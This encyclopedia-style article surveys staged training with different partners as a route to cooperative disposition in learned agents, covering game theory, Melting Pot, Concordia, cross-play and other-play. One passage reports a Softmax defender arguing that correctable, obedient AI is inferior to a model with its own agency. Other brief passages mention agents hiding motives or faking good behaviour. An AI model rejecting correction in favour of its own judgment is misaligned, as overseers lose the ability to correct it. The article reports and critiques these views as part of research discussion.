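# Staged exposure to other agents as a route to cooperation in learned agents

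## What staged exposure to other agents means

Staged exposure trains an artificial agent with partners that change from phase to phase according to a plan. A designer might pair the agent first with copies of itself, then with agents that somebody else trained, then with agents whose goals conflict with its own, and finally with people. The aim is a cooperative disposition, meaning a tendency to act for joint benefit that holds with partners and in situations the agent did not meet in training. The idea draws on machine learning, game theory and evolutionary biology. Part of its appeal is a loose comparison with childhood, in which a child knows a small family circle before meeting people outside it.

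### Learning, reward and three kinds of game

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that the actions that brought more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, the learned rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does. Nothing in this procedure refers to cooperation. The learner treats the other agents in the game, its co-players, as part of the environment, and its policy comes to cooperate when cooperating brought more reward with the co-players it met in training.

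Game theorists sort games by how the players' interests relate. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward, so they only need to coordinate, as when two people carry a sofa down a staircase. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, whatever one player gains the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Much of ordinary life is like this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* gives the examples of roads shared by human and automated drivers, the moderation of social networks, and climate negotiations.

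The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff. The exact values are conventional, and the dilemma comes from their ranking.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so defecting is better whatever the other player does. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

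Repeating the game can change which policy earns the most. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds against tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. Always cooperating earns 30, while always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The most profitable policy cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, when the co-player can no longer retaliate, for a total of 32. If the co-player always cooperates, the most profitable policy is to defect in every round, which earns 50. The same learning method can therefore produce a near-perfect cooperator or a thorough exploiter, depending on the co-player.

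The Stag Hunt poses a gentler problem. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, and either of them can catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. Abandoning a partner who hunts stag brings 3 instead of 4, so this is not a social dilemma in the strict sense. The obstacle is doubt about what the partner will do. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag brings 4*p* on average and hunting hare brings a certain 3, so stag is the better choice only when *p* exceeds three quarters.

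This is probably the simplest reason to expect the order of partners to matter. A learner whose early partners hunt hare one time in three will tend to settle on hare itself, and if those partners are also learning, its choice gives them good reason to hunt hare too. Had it started among reliable stag hunters, it might have learned to hunt stag and kept doing so among mixed partners, where it could not have formed the habit. But if the mixed partners keep hunting stag less than three-quarters of the time and training continues, the rewards push the agent back towards hare.

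With more than two players, the standard social dilemma is the public goods game. Each player starts with some coins and decides how many to put into a common pot. An organiser multiplies the pot and splits it equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing. With four players, 10 coins each and a multiplier of 1.6, every coin a player gives returns only 0.4 to that player, so each player always earns more by keeping it. If all four give everything, each ends with 16 coins, compared with 10 if nobody gives. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 22 and the others with 12 each.

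### Kind, amount and order

The designer of a training programme can vary the kind of partner an agent meets (copies of itself, strangers, rivals, people), the amount of exposure to each, and the order in which they appear. Staging refers to the order. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on the kind of partner but very little on order, and it is easy to mistake evidence about the kind of partner for evidence about staging.

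Suppose a laboratory trains agent A for a million games with copies of itself. Agent B gets the same training, then plays another million games with twenty agents from other laboratories. If B does much better than A with strangers, that doesn't show that agents should start with a narrow circle of partners and then widen it, because B has also played twice as many games and met twenty partners that A never saw. Giving A another million games with copies would equalize only the number of games. To isolate the effect of order, the laboratory needs an agent C that plays B's two million games with the partners shuffled together from the start. Any reliable difference between B and C is an order effect, meaning a difference in later behaviour that comes only from the sequence of partners. If C does as well as B, B's advantage came from the twenty added partners rather than the staging.

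### Autocurricula: other learners as an endless supply of problems

The broadest theoretical case for training agents among other agents comes from Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They begin with a lone player placing black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the task into Go, which has occupied millions of people for millennia. Researchers who train solitary agents face the same limit as the lone player, so they have to keep building new environments by hand. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues call this bottleneck "the problem problem".

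On this account, other learners remove the bottleneck because each one changes the task for the rest. When one player changes strategy, the best response to it (the policy that earns the most against it) changes too, so the co-player must learn a new strategy and how to carry it out move by move. In a rich environment, learning to carry it out is often the harder part. Once the co-player has done so, its new strategy changes the task for the first player. Leibo and colleagues call this self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, in contrast to an ordinary curriculum, in which a researcher changes the environment step by step. The agent needs no special incentive to explore, because the behavior that earns reward keeps changing.

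Competition between agents produces the familiar arms race, but it can also fail to produce lasting progress. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy loses to another, so a population of learners may cycle through the same strategies forever. When an agent trains against copies of itself, known as self-play, something similar happens if newer versions forget how to beat older ones. The usual remedy is to keep a large and varied set of past versions as opponents.

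Cooperation produces challenges too. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a fishery or common pasture, where each user gains by taking a little more and all lose when the resource collapses. One user's restraint changes almost nothing, so the group needs a rule, such as a penalty for overuse. But somebody has to take on the burden of enforcing the penalty, and each member would rather leave that to the others, which creates a new social dilemma about enforcement. Leibo and colleagues call this a "no-free lunch" property, because solving one dilemma creates another elsewhere. They cite a 2018 simulation by Hughes and others, in which some agents learned to punish those who took too much, as a hint that learning agents can take the first step. However, the designers of that simulation had built an aversion to unequal payoffs into the agents' rewards, so exposure to other agents did not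 produce the punishment by itself.

Leibo and colleagues argue from biology and earlier results, not from new experiments. They ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety and answer "Perhaps not", since cycles may stop anything from accumulating. Their theory fits staged exposure imperfectly, because nobody plans the sequence in an autocurriculum, whereas the designer of a staged programme wants to choose it. The theory also predicts innovation, which need not be friendly. One evolutionary account that the paper discusses traces human intelligence to the advantage of manipulating other members of one's group. The theory gives a reason to think that agents raised among agents will become more capable, but it doesn't address whether they will become more cooperative.

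### Cannell's simulated societies

Jake Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes to raise agents in simulated societies and measure how altruistic they become. A simbox is a simulation sandbox, a sealed virtual world whose inhabitants do not know they are in a simulation. The simplest could be a text adventure run on a language model, and later ones would look like video games. Cannell would set them in low-technology or magical worlds, so the agents lack even the concept of a computer.

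An agent in such a world starts out selfish. Its first goal is "empowerment", roughly its own ability to influence what happens next, because Cannell thinks no agent can learn complex behaviour without such a drive. To succeed among other agents it has to predict them, so it builds internal models of what they want. The designers then make those learned models replace empowerment as the agent's goal. By the end of its development the agent is supposed to pursue what others want, or at least their power to get it. The hard part is finding which of the agent's billions of changing connections represent other agents' interests. Cannell suggests building in a simple circuit that responds to roughly the same thing, and using it to identify the better, learned representation as that forms. Cannell supposes evolution tied learned concepts to inborn drives in the same way.

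Human judges watch and score the agents but never show them the scores, which removes one motive to fake good behaviour. The last test comes when one agent has won supreme power over its world. It can give up its own life to resurrect and empower everyone else, or sacrifice their lives to keep its power. The simulators could also copy the losing agents out of the simulation and ask them which winner's world they would like to live in. Cannell wants these worlds to have no religion of divine judgement, because an agent that expects a reward in the afterlife has a selfish reason to behave well.

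Cannell proposes this design but reports no trial of it. It also differs from staged exposure because the decisive change over the agent's lifetime is in its goal. If such agents turned out altruistic, the rewiring might be the cause, and the other agents might have contributed little more than material for the models.

### Softmax and "organic alignment"

Softmax, founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, comes closest to a working programme of staged exposure. *Align to flourish*, its mission statement of April 2025, defines organic alignment as what happens when individuals who depend on one another adopt the flourishing of the whole group as a shared goal. The model is the body, in which liver cells and muscle cells do quite different things but both serve the organism.

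In this programme, agents first learn to align in small groups, inside simple game-like worlds. Each successful group then counts as a larger agent, and the behaviour of these larger agents becomes the training environment for more capable ones. The cycle repeats at growing scale until the agents can align with humans in the same way. Softmax contrasts this with what it calls hierarchical alignment, in which a person or a set of rules controls the AI. Such control fails when the person or rules in charge are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI becomes more intelligent, so it works best when the AI is weak and control is least needed.

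*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), a later essay from the company, gives a more practical argument. It discusses an online poll in which everyone presses one of two buttons. Those who press red survive whatever happens, and those who press blue survive only if most people press blue. Language models that answered quickly leaned towards blue, while models that reasoned at length more often chose red, on the ground that red is never the worse choice for oneself. Agarwal does not put much weight on this, since small changes of wording alter the answers. The essay's main point is that the right button depends on the population one is in, so neither a kindly reflex nor a solitary calculation is enough to choose it. Models became far better at programming once they trained on code that was run and either passed or failed, and Agarwal expects social reasoning to need the same kind of training,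 in environments where bargaining, reputation and broken trust have consequences. The analogy is imperfect because tests show whether a program passes, but nobody has an equally clear check for whether an agent has cooperated well.

*Align to flourish* describes simulations but reports no findings from them. *Alignment first intelligence later*, a post by a researcher whom Softmax has funded, reports that the simulated agents tend to discover stable roles that support the group, but it gives no figures and no comparison with agents trained in some other way. Softmax now also runs leagues of multiplayer games for people and their coding agents, and tells visitors that the cooperation and negotiation skills agents earn there "carry into the real world". A test of cooperative disposition would have to establish that the skills carry over, but Softmax only promises that they do. Bloomin and Shear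 returned to the theory in October 2026 with "Origins of Trust", an essay that Softmax introduces in *Essays and research* by saying there are two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from.

### Would such agents care about people?

Agents that are trained together may come to care only about one another. A commenter on *Alignment first intelligence later* warned that organically aligned AIs could start to see humans as parasites on the greater whole, and saw many parallels in biology and human history. Leibo and colleagues observe that competition between insect colonies tends to strengthen cooperation within each colony, because the more cohesive colonies win. If groups of artificial agents learned to cooperate under similar pressure, the same training could produce both loyalty to insiders and hostility to outsiders.

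Agents may also cooperate only while it benefits them. The ten-round player described earlier cooperates for nine rounds, so its record up to that point is identical to that of an agent that would never defect. More training against the same partner only makes the last-round defection more reliable. Agarwal concedes much of this, noting that multicellular organisms get cancer, that human societies have practiced slavery, and that agents in an arms race may get better at hiding their motives.

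Another commenter had asked for AIs that accept correction and follow a written specification precisely. A defender of the approach, writing of "our view on alignment", agreed that it cannot produce such a system and is not meant to, but argued that the alternative is worse. The defender said that any fixed specification of goodness is a simplified model and will fail in situations far from those its writers had in mind. The defender also argued that a perfectly obedient AI is no safer, because someone will eventually give it a bad order, and that the only stable outcome is one in which "the model has agency and chooses to care about us".

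That is a serious complaint about obedience, but it doesn't address the worry about parasites. It describes a desirable agent without settling whether a social upbringing would produce one. Softmax's order makes this harder to judge because people come last, and years of success among small groups of agents would be weak evidence about the step that people most need to go well. Cannell at least has a test for agents that cooperate only when it benefits them, which is to give them power in a simulated society first and see what they do once they no longer gain from cooperating. But the test is only as good as the simulation. A village of a few dozen might expose an agent that harms everyone around it, but would reveal little about how that agent treats strangers.

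## Defining and testing a cooperative disposition

An agent's training reward is also a poor guide to how it will treat unfamiliar agents, because the reward can be high for at least three reasons that have little to do with a cooperative disposition.

A private convention is an arbitrary shared way of acting that works only if the partner follows it too. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two players who each pull one of ten levers and earn a point only if they pull the same one. Two agents that train together soon settle on, say, the fourth lever and earn the point every time. If one of them then meets an agent from another training run, which settled on its own lever, they match about one time in ten. In a slight variant of this game, Hu and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves earned the full point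 in training but failed entirely with agents from other runs.

A good score may also come from the partner doing all the work. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired agents with people in Overcooked, a cooking game in which both players share the reward for each soup. They counted how often one player's action enabled a useful action by the other, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other carries it to the pot. The correlation between this count and the reward was 0.81 in a kitchen that required both players, but only 0.19 in one where either player could do the whole job alone. A good score in the second kitchen was therefore weak evidence that the two had worked together.

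Finally, the partner may be too generous, like the unconditional cooperator in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, against which constant defection pays best.

The designer has to decide before training what will count as success, and with which partners. Partners held out for the test are unfamiliar to the agent only if they are never used in training. Even then, they become less useful as a test if the designer keeps adjusting the training to raise the agent's score with them. Choosing the test after training is worse, because a designer who searches through enough partners and games will find some in which almost any agent looks cooperative.

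### The cross-play matrix

The usual first test is cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure. Researchers train several agents by the same method, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance events in training. They then pair every agent with every other and with a copy of itself, and record the average scores in a matrix. The mean of the diagonal is the self-play score, the mean of the other cells is the cross-play score, and the difference between them is the gap.

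Here is an invented example with four agents and a maximum score of 20. The rows show the agent in the first seat, and the columns show the agent in the second.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 15 | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 18 | 16 |

The diagonal adds up to 72, so the average self-play score is 18. The other twelve cells add up to 90, so the average cross-play score is 7.5 and the gap is 10.5. But no pair scores close to 7.5. A and B do well together, as do C and D, and every pairing between the two groups scores 4 or less. Training most likely produced two incompatible conventions. Had the laboratory trained only A and B, it would have found a cross-play score of 16 and a gap of 2, and might have concluded that its method makes agents that can work with anyone.

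Wolski and colleagues found that real cross-play scores also tend to cluster around several values, so results from only a few agents can be misleading. They trained eight agents for each version of their method, and in one version three of the eight were noticeably weaker than the rest. They also warn against treating every cell as independent evidence. Each agent in the example appears in six of the twelve off-diagonal cells, so one unusual agent can distort half of them. To estimate the uncertainty, they use each agent in only one pairing, which would leave two independent pairs in the example.

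To compare pairs on a common scale, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides the sum of a pair's two cross-play scores by the sum of its two self-play scores. This gives (17 + 15) / (18 + 18), or 0.89, for A and B, and (3 + 2) / (18 + 20), or 0.13, for A and C. If two agents score zero with each other and with copies of themselves, the paper sets the ratio to 1 because they have failed in the same way. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose of grouping similar agents, but as a test of cooperation it would give a perfect score to a method whose agents all score zero. Wolski and colleagues avoid this by requiring a minimum self-play score, which ruled out 11 of their 22 versions.

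It also matters how much an agent's unfamiliar partners differ from it. Agents that differ only in their random seed are very similar, so *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) also tests agents with partners from other training methods. Wolski and colleagues tried an intermediate test, varying technical details such as the type of neural network, as separate teams might when they write their own code for the same method. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together on average, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same version. This is reassuring about the simpler test, which varies only the seed, though the result covers one method in one game.

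A large gap can come from unfamiliar situations as well as clashing conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, traced most failures with strangers in the original Overcooked to unfamiliar situations. A new partner might leave onions and dishes where the agent never saw them in training, so the agent has not learned how to respond. If a wider circle of partners improves an agent's score, the reason may simply be that the agent has encountered more situations in training.

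In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the gap was small: five separately trained driving agents did about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. But a small gap shows only that the agents are compatible. If every agent learns to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each earns 1 point a round with copies and strangers alike, so the gap is zero even though no agent cooperates.

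### Probes with fixed players

To find out what an agent does to partners kinder or harsher than itself, a designer can pair it with players whose behaviour never changes. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, use one player that always cooperates and one that always defects, and calculate three numbers:

- *Self-match* is the agent's score with a copy of itself.
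- *Safety* is the agent's score against the defector, minus what a second defector would earn in its place. A large negative number means that the agent is easy to exploit.
- *Incentive to cooperate* is what a partner earns by always cooperating with the agent, minus what it earns by always defecting. A positive number means that cooperating with this agent pays.

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, they come out as follows.

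| Agent | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | −10 | −20 |
| Always defects | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | −1 | +16 |

Tit for tat loses one point to the defector, in the first round, and is the only one of the three strategies that gives a partner an incentive to cooperate.

The same measures work in games where no single move is labelled "cooperate". Lerer and Peysakhovich tested them in Coins, where two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. They trained the cooperative probe by rewarding agents for both players' total score, and the defecting probe by rewarding each agent only for its own. The pure cooperator scored 68 with its copy, −58 for safety and −41 for incentive. An agent that switched between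 the two policies, depending on how much its partner had gained by not cooperating, scored 63, −16 and +33 on the same measures. A stricter agent defected permanently as soon as its partner made a move it didn't expect. It scored only 2 with its own copy, no better than pure defection, because even harmless differences made it defect.

They also froze each agent and let a new learner train against it. The learner came to exploit the unconditional cooperator but to cooperate with the agent that switched. This tests an agent more thoroughly than a scripted defector does, because a learner can find weaknesses the designer did not think of.

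Two test partners, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, are still too few to distinguish all the behaviours that matter here. A useful third partner plays tit for tat but occasionally defects by mistake. With all three, a designer can write working definitions of five dispositions.

| Disposition | With an unconditional cooperator | With an unconditional defector | With tit for tat that sometimes slips |
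|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Cooperates, even when defecting would pay | Soon stops cooperating | Forgives the slip and goes on cooperating |
| Naive generosity | Cooperates | Keeps cooperating at a loss | Cooperates |
| Strict reciprocity | Cooperates | Defects after the first defection | Retaliates after every slip |
| Exploitation | Defects | Defects | Cooperates only while retaliation threatens |
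| Avoidance | Keeps away | Keeps away | Keeps away |

Strict reciprocity and cooperation produce the same behavior until a player makes a mistake. If both players follow tit for tat, one mistake makes them take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Exploitation is hardest to detect when the partner can retaliate, so the designer should look closely at how the agent behaves in the last round and with partners that never retaliate.

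Testing for avoidance requires a game in which the agent can stay out of its partner's way, which the plain Prisoner's Dilemma does not allow. The designer can then compare the partner's reward with what it would get if the agent stood still, and count how many of the partner's offers the agent takes up. Biswas and colleagues counted offers from a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to use. Of four agents designed to work with strangers, two ignored every offer, and the other two ignored 89% and 76%. An agent may ignore an offer because it doesn't recognise it. Biswas and colleagues think that agents rarely try cooperative strategies in training when they can already get reward by working alone. With human partners, the agents left 70 to 98% of offers unused in the kitchen where help was optional, but only 37 to 41% where it was necessary.

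### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test in which agents play with partners they had not met in training. Melting Pot applies to testing the idea behind autocurricula, that each new set of co-players turns a familiar game into a new problem.

The test has three components. The *substrate* is the physical world and its rules, such as a map with apples that grow back slowly. The *focal population* is the group of agents being tested. The *background population* is a group of agents that the test's designers trained separately. A substrate with a particular background population is called a *scenario*. Researchers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, including staged exposure, but never with the background population. The main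 score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

In a "resident" scenario, the focal agents are the majority, and the test measures whether their conventions hold up when a few unfamiliar agents join them. In a "visitor" scenario, they are the minority and have to work out the conventions of the group they join. Another version fills every role with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. This exposes agents that have specialised in one job and depend on others to do the rest.

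*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou et al., 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players collect tokens that stand for cooperation or defection, and when two players interact, their payoffs depend on the tokens they hold. The background partners include unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit for tat with and without occasional mistakes, and players that permanently stop cooperating after one or two defections. One partner cooperates for a while and then defects. Another starts by defecting but switches to tit for tat if the agent punishes it, so an agent that gives up on every defector would miss the chance to get this one to cooperate.

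The first round of results showed that training scores can be a poor guide to test performance. Leibo and colleagues compared agents that earned their own reward with "prosocial" agents that shared rewards during training. In versions of the Stag Hunt and of another coordination game, some prosocial agents did about as well as selfish ones in training but much worse in the test scenarios. They had learned only how to cooperate with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. This naive generosity came from training among partners who were all equally prosocial. Yet in Clean Up, where players must leave the harvest to clean a shared river, only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents acting at random.

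Melting Pot's main score does not measure cooperative disposition. Agapiou and colleagues point out that an agent facing an unconditional cooperator scores highest by always defecting. A designer looking for cooperation must therefore also check how well the background players score, which Leibo and colleagues propose as a secondary measure. Background players usually scored higher alongside prosocial agents than alongside other agents, with exceptions in games where the prosocial agents had not learned to do their share of the work.

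Comparisons with a baseline can also mislead. Melting Pot rescales its scores so that the worst agent, usually one acting at random, gets 0 and the best gets 1. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked good, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks, while the trained agents interfered with them.

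### The Concordia contest

Melting Pot tests agents with new partners but hardly tests them in new situations, because they already know the world they are tested in. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 contest for language-model agents in which both the partners and the situations were new. Concordia is a text-only simulator in which each agent describes what it wants to do and a "game master", also run on a language model, decides what happens.

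The contest used five kinds of social problem:

- friends choosing a pub when they have different favourites and some pubs may be closed
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike, when each would rather keep earning while the others strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with time to talk beforehand

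The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding gains for others too. This partly avoids Melting Pot's problem of rewarding exploitation. They also included some uncooperative partners to identify agents that would cooperate with anyone.

All entrants used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and submitted only the surrounding code, which handled things like memory and the questions the model answered before acting. They could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation changed the time, place, number of players and partners. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require, so that they could not fit the labels to the results.

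Of 197 participants, 25 teams submitted final agents. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion most clearly distinguished the best agents from the baseline.

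In a last round, the five leading entries and the baseline played one another. The previously first-ranked entry finished last, behind the baseline, and the fourth-ranked entry won. So even among the best agents, an agent's ranking depended heavily on its partners. Several participants also reported much higher scores during practice than in the final evaluation, which suggests they had fitted their agents to the public scenarios.

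Smith and colleagues note that the model sometimes produced meaningless output, so some failures may have had nothing to do with cooperation. The scores come from a small 2024 model and are a poor guide to what current models can do. The contest also provides no evidence about staged exposure, because entrants changed the code around the model and did not train the model itself. It is useful here as a template for a test with new partners, new situations and expectations fixed in advance.

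### Isolating the effect of order

Suppose a laboratory wants to test whether the order in which an agent meets two groups of training partners affects what it learns. Group A has ten players that cooperate as long as the agent does, and group B has ten that defect one time in three. The laboratory freezes all twenty so that they stop learning. Otherwise, their behavior could change depending on when the agent met them, and the comparison would no longer test order alone.

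The experiment then trains three sets of agents. The first plays a million episodes with group A and then a million with group B, the second does the reverse, and the third plays the same two million episodes in shuffled order. The starting networks and all training settings match across the three sets. The learning rate, which controls how much an agent changes after each batch of experience, should stay constant. Many training recipes lower it over time, which would give more influence to whichever group comes first. Separate runs can produce quite different agents, so each set needs perhaps twenty independent runs. The amount of evidence depends on the number of runs, not the number of episodes.

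All the agents then take the same test, with learning switched off. It includes the fixed probes, held-out partners that resemble A, others that resemble B and some that resemble neither, and at least one unfamiliar game. Afterwards every agent trains for another half a million episodes on the same shuffled mixture of A and B and takes the test again. The retest is needed because an agent that has just spent a million episodes with unreliable partners may cooperate less with all partners for a while. That would be an order effect, but if it soon wore off, it would not justify designing a training programme around it.

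| First test | Retest | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All three equal | All three equal | The kind and amount of partners matter, but their order does not |
| A-then-B ahead of both others | Still ahead | Starting with reliable partners has a lasting benefit |
| A-then-B ahead of both others | All three equal | The benefit is temporary |
| A-then-B equal to shuffled, B-then-A behind | Unchanged | Starting with unreliable partners does harm, but staging is no better than shuffling |
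| Shuffled ahead of both others | Still ahead | Training in separate blocks does harm, perhaps because agents forget earlier partners |
| All three equal | A-then-B ahead | Early partners changed how the agent learns from later ones |

Without the shuffled set, we could compare only the two orders, and a benefit from starting with A would look the same as harm from starting with B. The difference matters because only the benefit would be a reason to stage the training.

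Higher average earnings in the test would not establish a cooperative disposition either. Agents that met A first might earn more because they had learned to trust, or because they had learned that generous partners are easy to exploit. Their behaviour towards the unconditional cooperator, and that partner's own earnings, would help to distinguish these explanations.

The experiment needs many more training runs as the programme adds groups of partners. Two groups can appear in two orders, three groups in six and four groups in twenty-four, and varying the length of the phases adds further conditions. A laboratory with a four-stage programme could test only a few of the twenty-four orders, and it would have to choose them before seeing any results.

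## Training with copies of the agent: self-play and other-play

The easiest partner to provide for a learning agent is a copy of itself, which is always available, improves as fast as the agent does, and doesn't have to be designed. This makes self-play the obvious first phase of a staged programme, so a designer needs to know what habits an agent carries from it into later phases.

### What self-play optimises

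In a common-interest game, the players in the first and second seats follow policies π₁ and π₂, and *J*(π₁, π₂) is the shared reward they earn per game on average. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest *J* by having the learner play both seats and adjust both policies after each batch of games. Only the pair's joint score counts, so π₁ may come to depend on any peculiarity of π₂, however arbitrary.

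The artificial-looking habits that self-play produces do little harm in a two-player zero-sum game. Each seat has its own reward, and self-play improves each policy against the other. If training converges, the first-seat policy wins at least some amount *v* on average against any opponent, and the second-seat policy loses at most *v* on average to any opponent. Another training run may find quite different policies, but with the same guarantees. A first-seat policy from one run therefore wins exactly *v* on average against a second-seat policy from the other. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, cite this interchangeability, a result of John Nash's, to explain why such habits are no problem in chess, Go and poker.

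Self-play has no such guarantee in common-interest games. Treutlein and colleagues imagine robots that have to avoid collisions by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Some self-play runs would produce robots that swerve left, and others would produce robots that swerve right. Each robot does perfectly with its own training partner, but robots from different runs crash half the time. Hu and colleagues similarly observe that self-play agents tend to develop "inhuman" strategies in complex games, citing an Overcooked study by Carroll and others.

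### The lever game

Hu and colleagues made the problem precise with a variant of their ten-lever matching game, in which nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9. The players cannot communicate, and nothing distinguishes the nine better levers from one another.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, so an agent paired with its copy earns 1.0 every time. Two separately trained agents choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. They would have earned 0.9 if both had pulled the 0.9 lever, which each could pick out without any agreement because it is the only one of its kind. But self-play will never choose that lever, because it maximises an agent's score with a copy of itself and the other levers pay more.

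Adding more self-play partners would not solve this by itself. Suppose a designer trains a new agent with a hundred self-play agents, each of which pulls one of the nine better levers. The new agent would earn roughly 0.11 from any of those nine and nothing from the 0.9 lever, so it would learn to avoid the only lever on which strangers could coordinate. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to such a population is to choose among the nine at random.

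### How other-play works

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play for zero-shot coordination, or working well with a new partner without any practice together. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but other-play prevents the two from relying on shared labels.

The method starts from the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of the states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a square room with its goal in the centre. A mirror image of the room is the same problem, provided that "left" and "right" are also swapped in the robot's controls. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine better levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because that would change the rewards.

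A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If π₂ always pulls the fourth lever and φ exchanges the fourth and seventh levers, then φ(π₂) always pulls the seventh. Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), whereas other-play maximises

E_φ [ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where E_φ is the average over all symmetries, each equally likely. The agent has to do well with a partner that follows the same policy under labels it cannot predict.

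Suppose an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and one of the other nine the rest of the time. Paired with its relabelled copy, it earns on average 0.9*q*² from matches on the 0.9 lever and (1 − *q*)²/9 from matches on the others. The total is 0.11 when *q* is 0 and reaches its maximum, 0.9, when *q* is 1. In 30 training runs by Hu and colleagues, other-play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and earned as much with agents from other runs as they had in training.

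Only the partner's labels change in the objective, but this is equivalent to changing both players' labels independently. The proof takes three steps.

1. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing. For any symmetry ψ, therefore, *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) = *J*(ψ(π₁), ψ(φ(π₂))).
2. Applying φ and then ψ is also a symmetry. If φ is equally likely to be any symmetry, so is this combination, whatever ψ happens to be.
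3. Averaging over ψ as well therefore gives the score of ψ(π₁) with φ′(π₂), where ψ and φ′ are independent random symmetries.

So a policy's other-play score equals the score of two players who each pick a random relabelling before the game and keep it throughout. In the lever game, the policy "pull the fourth lever" becomes "pull one of the nine at random", which is how a collection of separately trained self-play agents behaves.

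Hu and colleagues conclude that designers who cannot agree on labels should all use other-play. They argue that a training method with no access to labels will, over many runs, produce a policy and each of its relabelled versions equally often. The designer can only choose which set of relabelled versions to draw from, and other-play gives the set with the highest average score. If one designer uses other-play, another cannot do better with a different method.

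In other-play, the training program draws a random relabelling for each agent at the start of every game and uses it to translate what the agent sees and does. The rest of the training stays the same, so a designer can add other-play to almost any self-play method, but must first list the game's symmetries.

### Results in Hanabi

The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The team has three lives and loses one whenever somebody plays a card out of order.

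The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them separately for each agent, leaving hints about numbers unchanged. If one agent uses a red hint to mean "play your first card", its partner sees the hint as green in one game and white in the next, and cannot learn the code.

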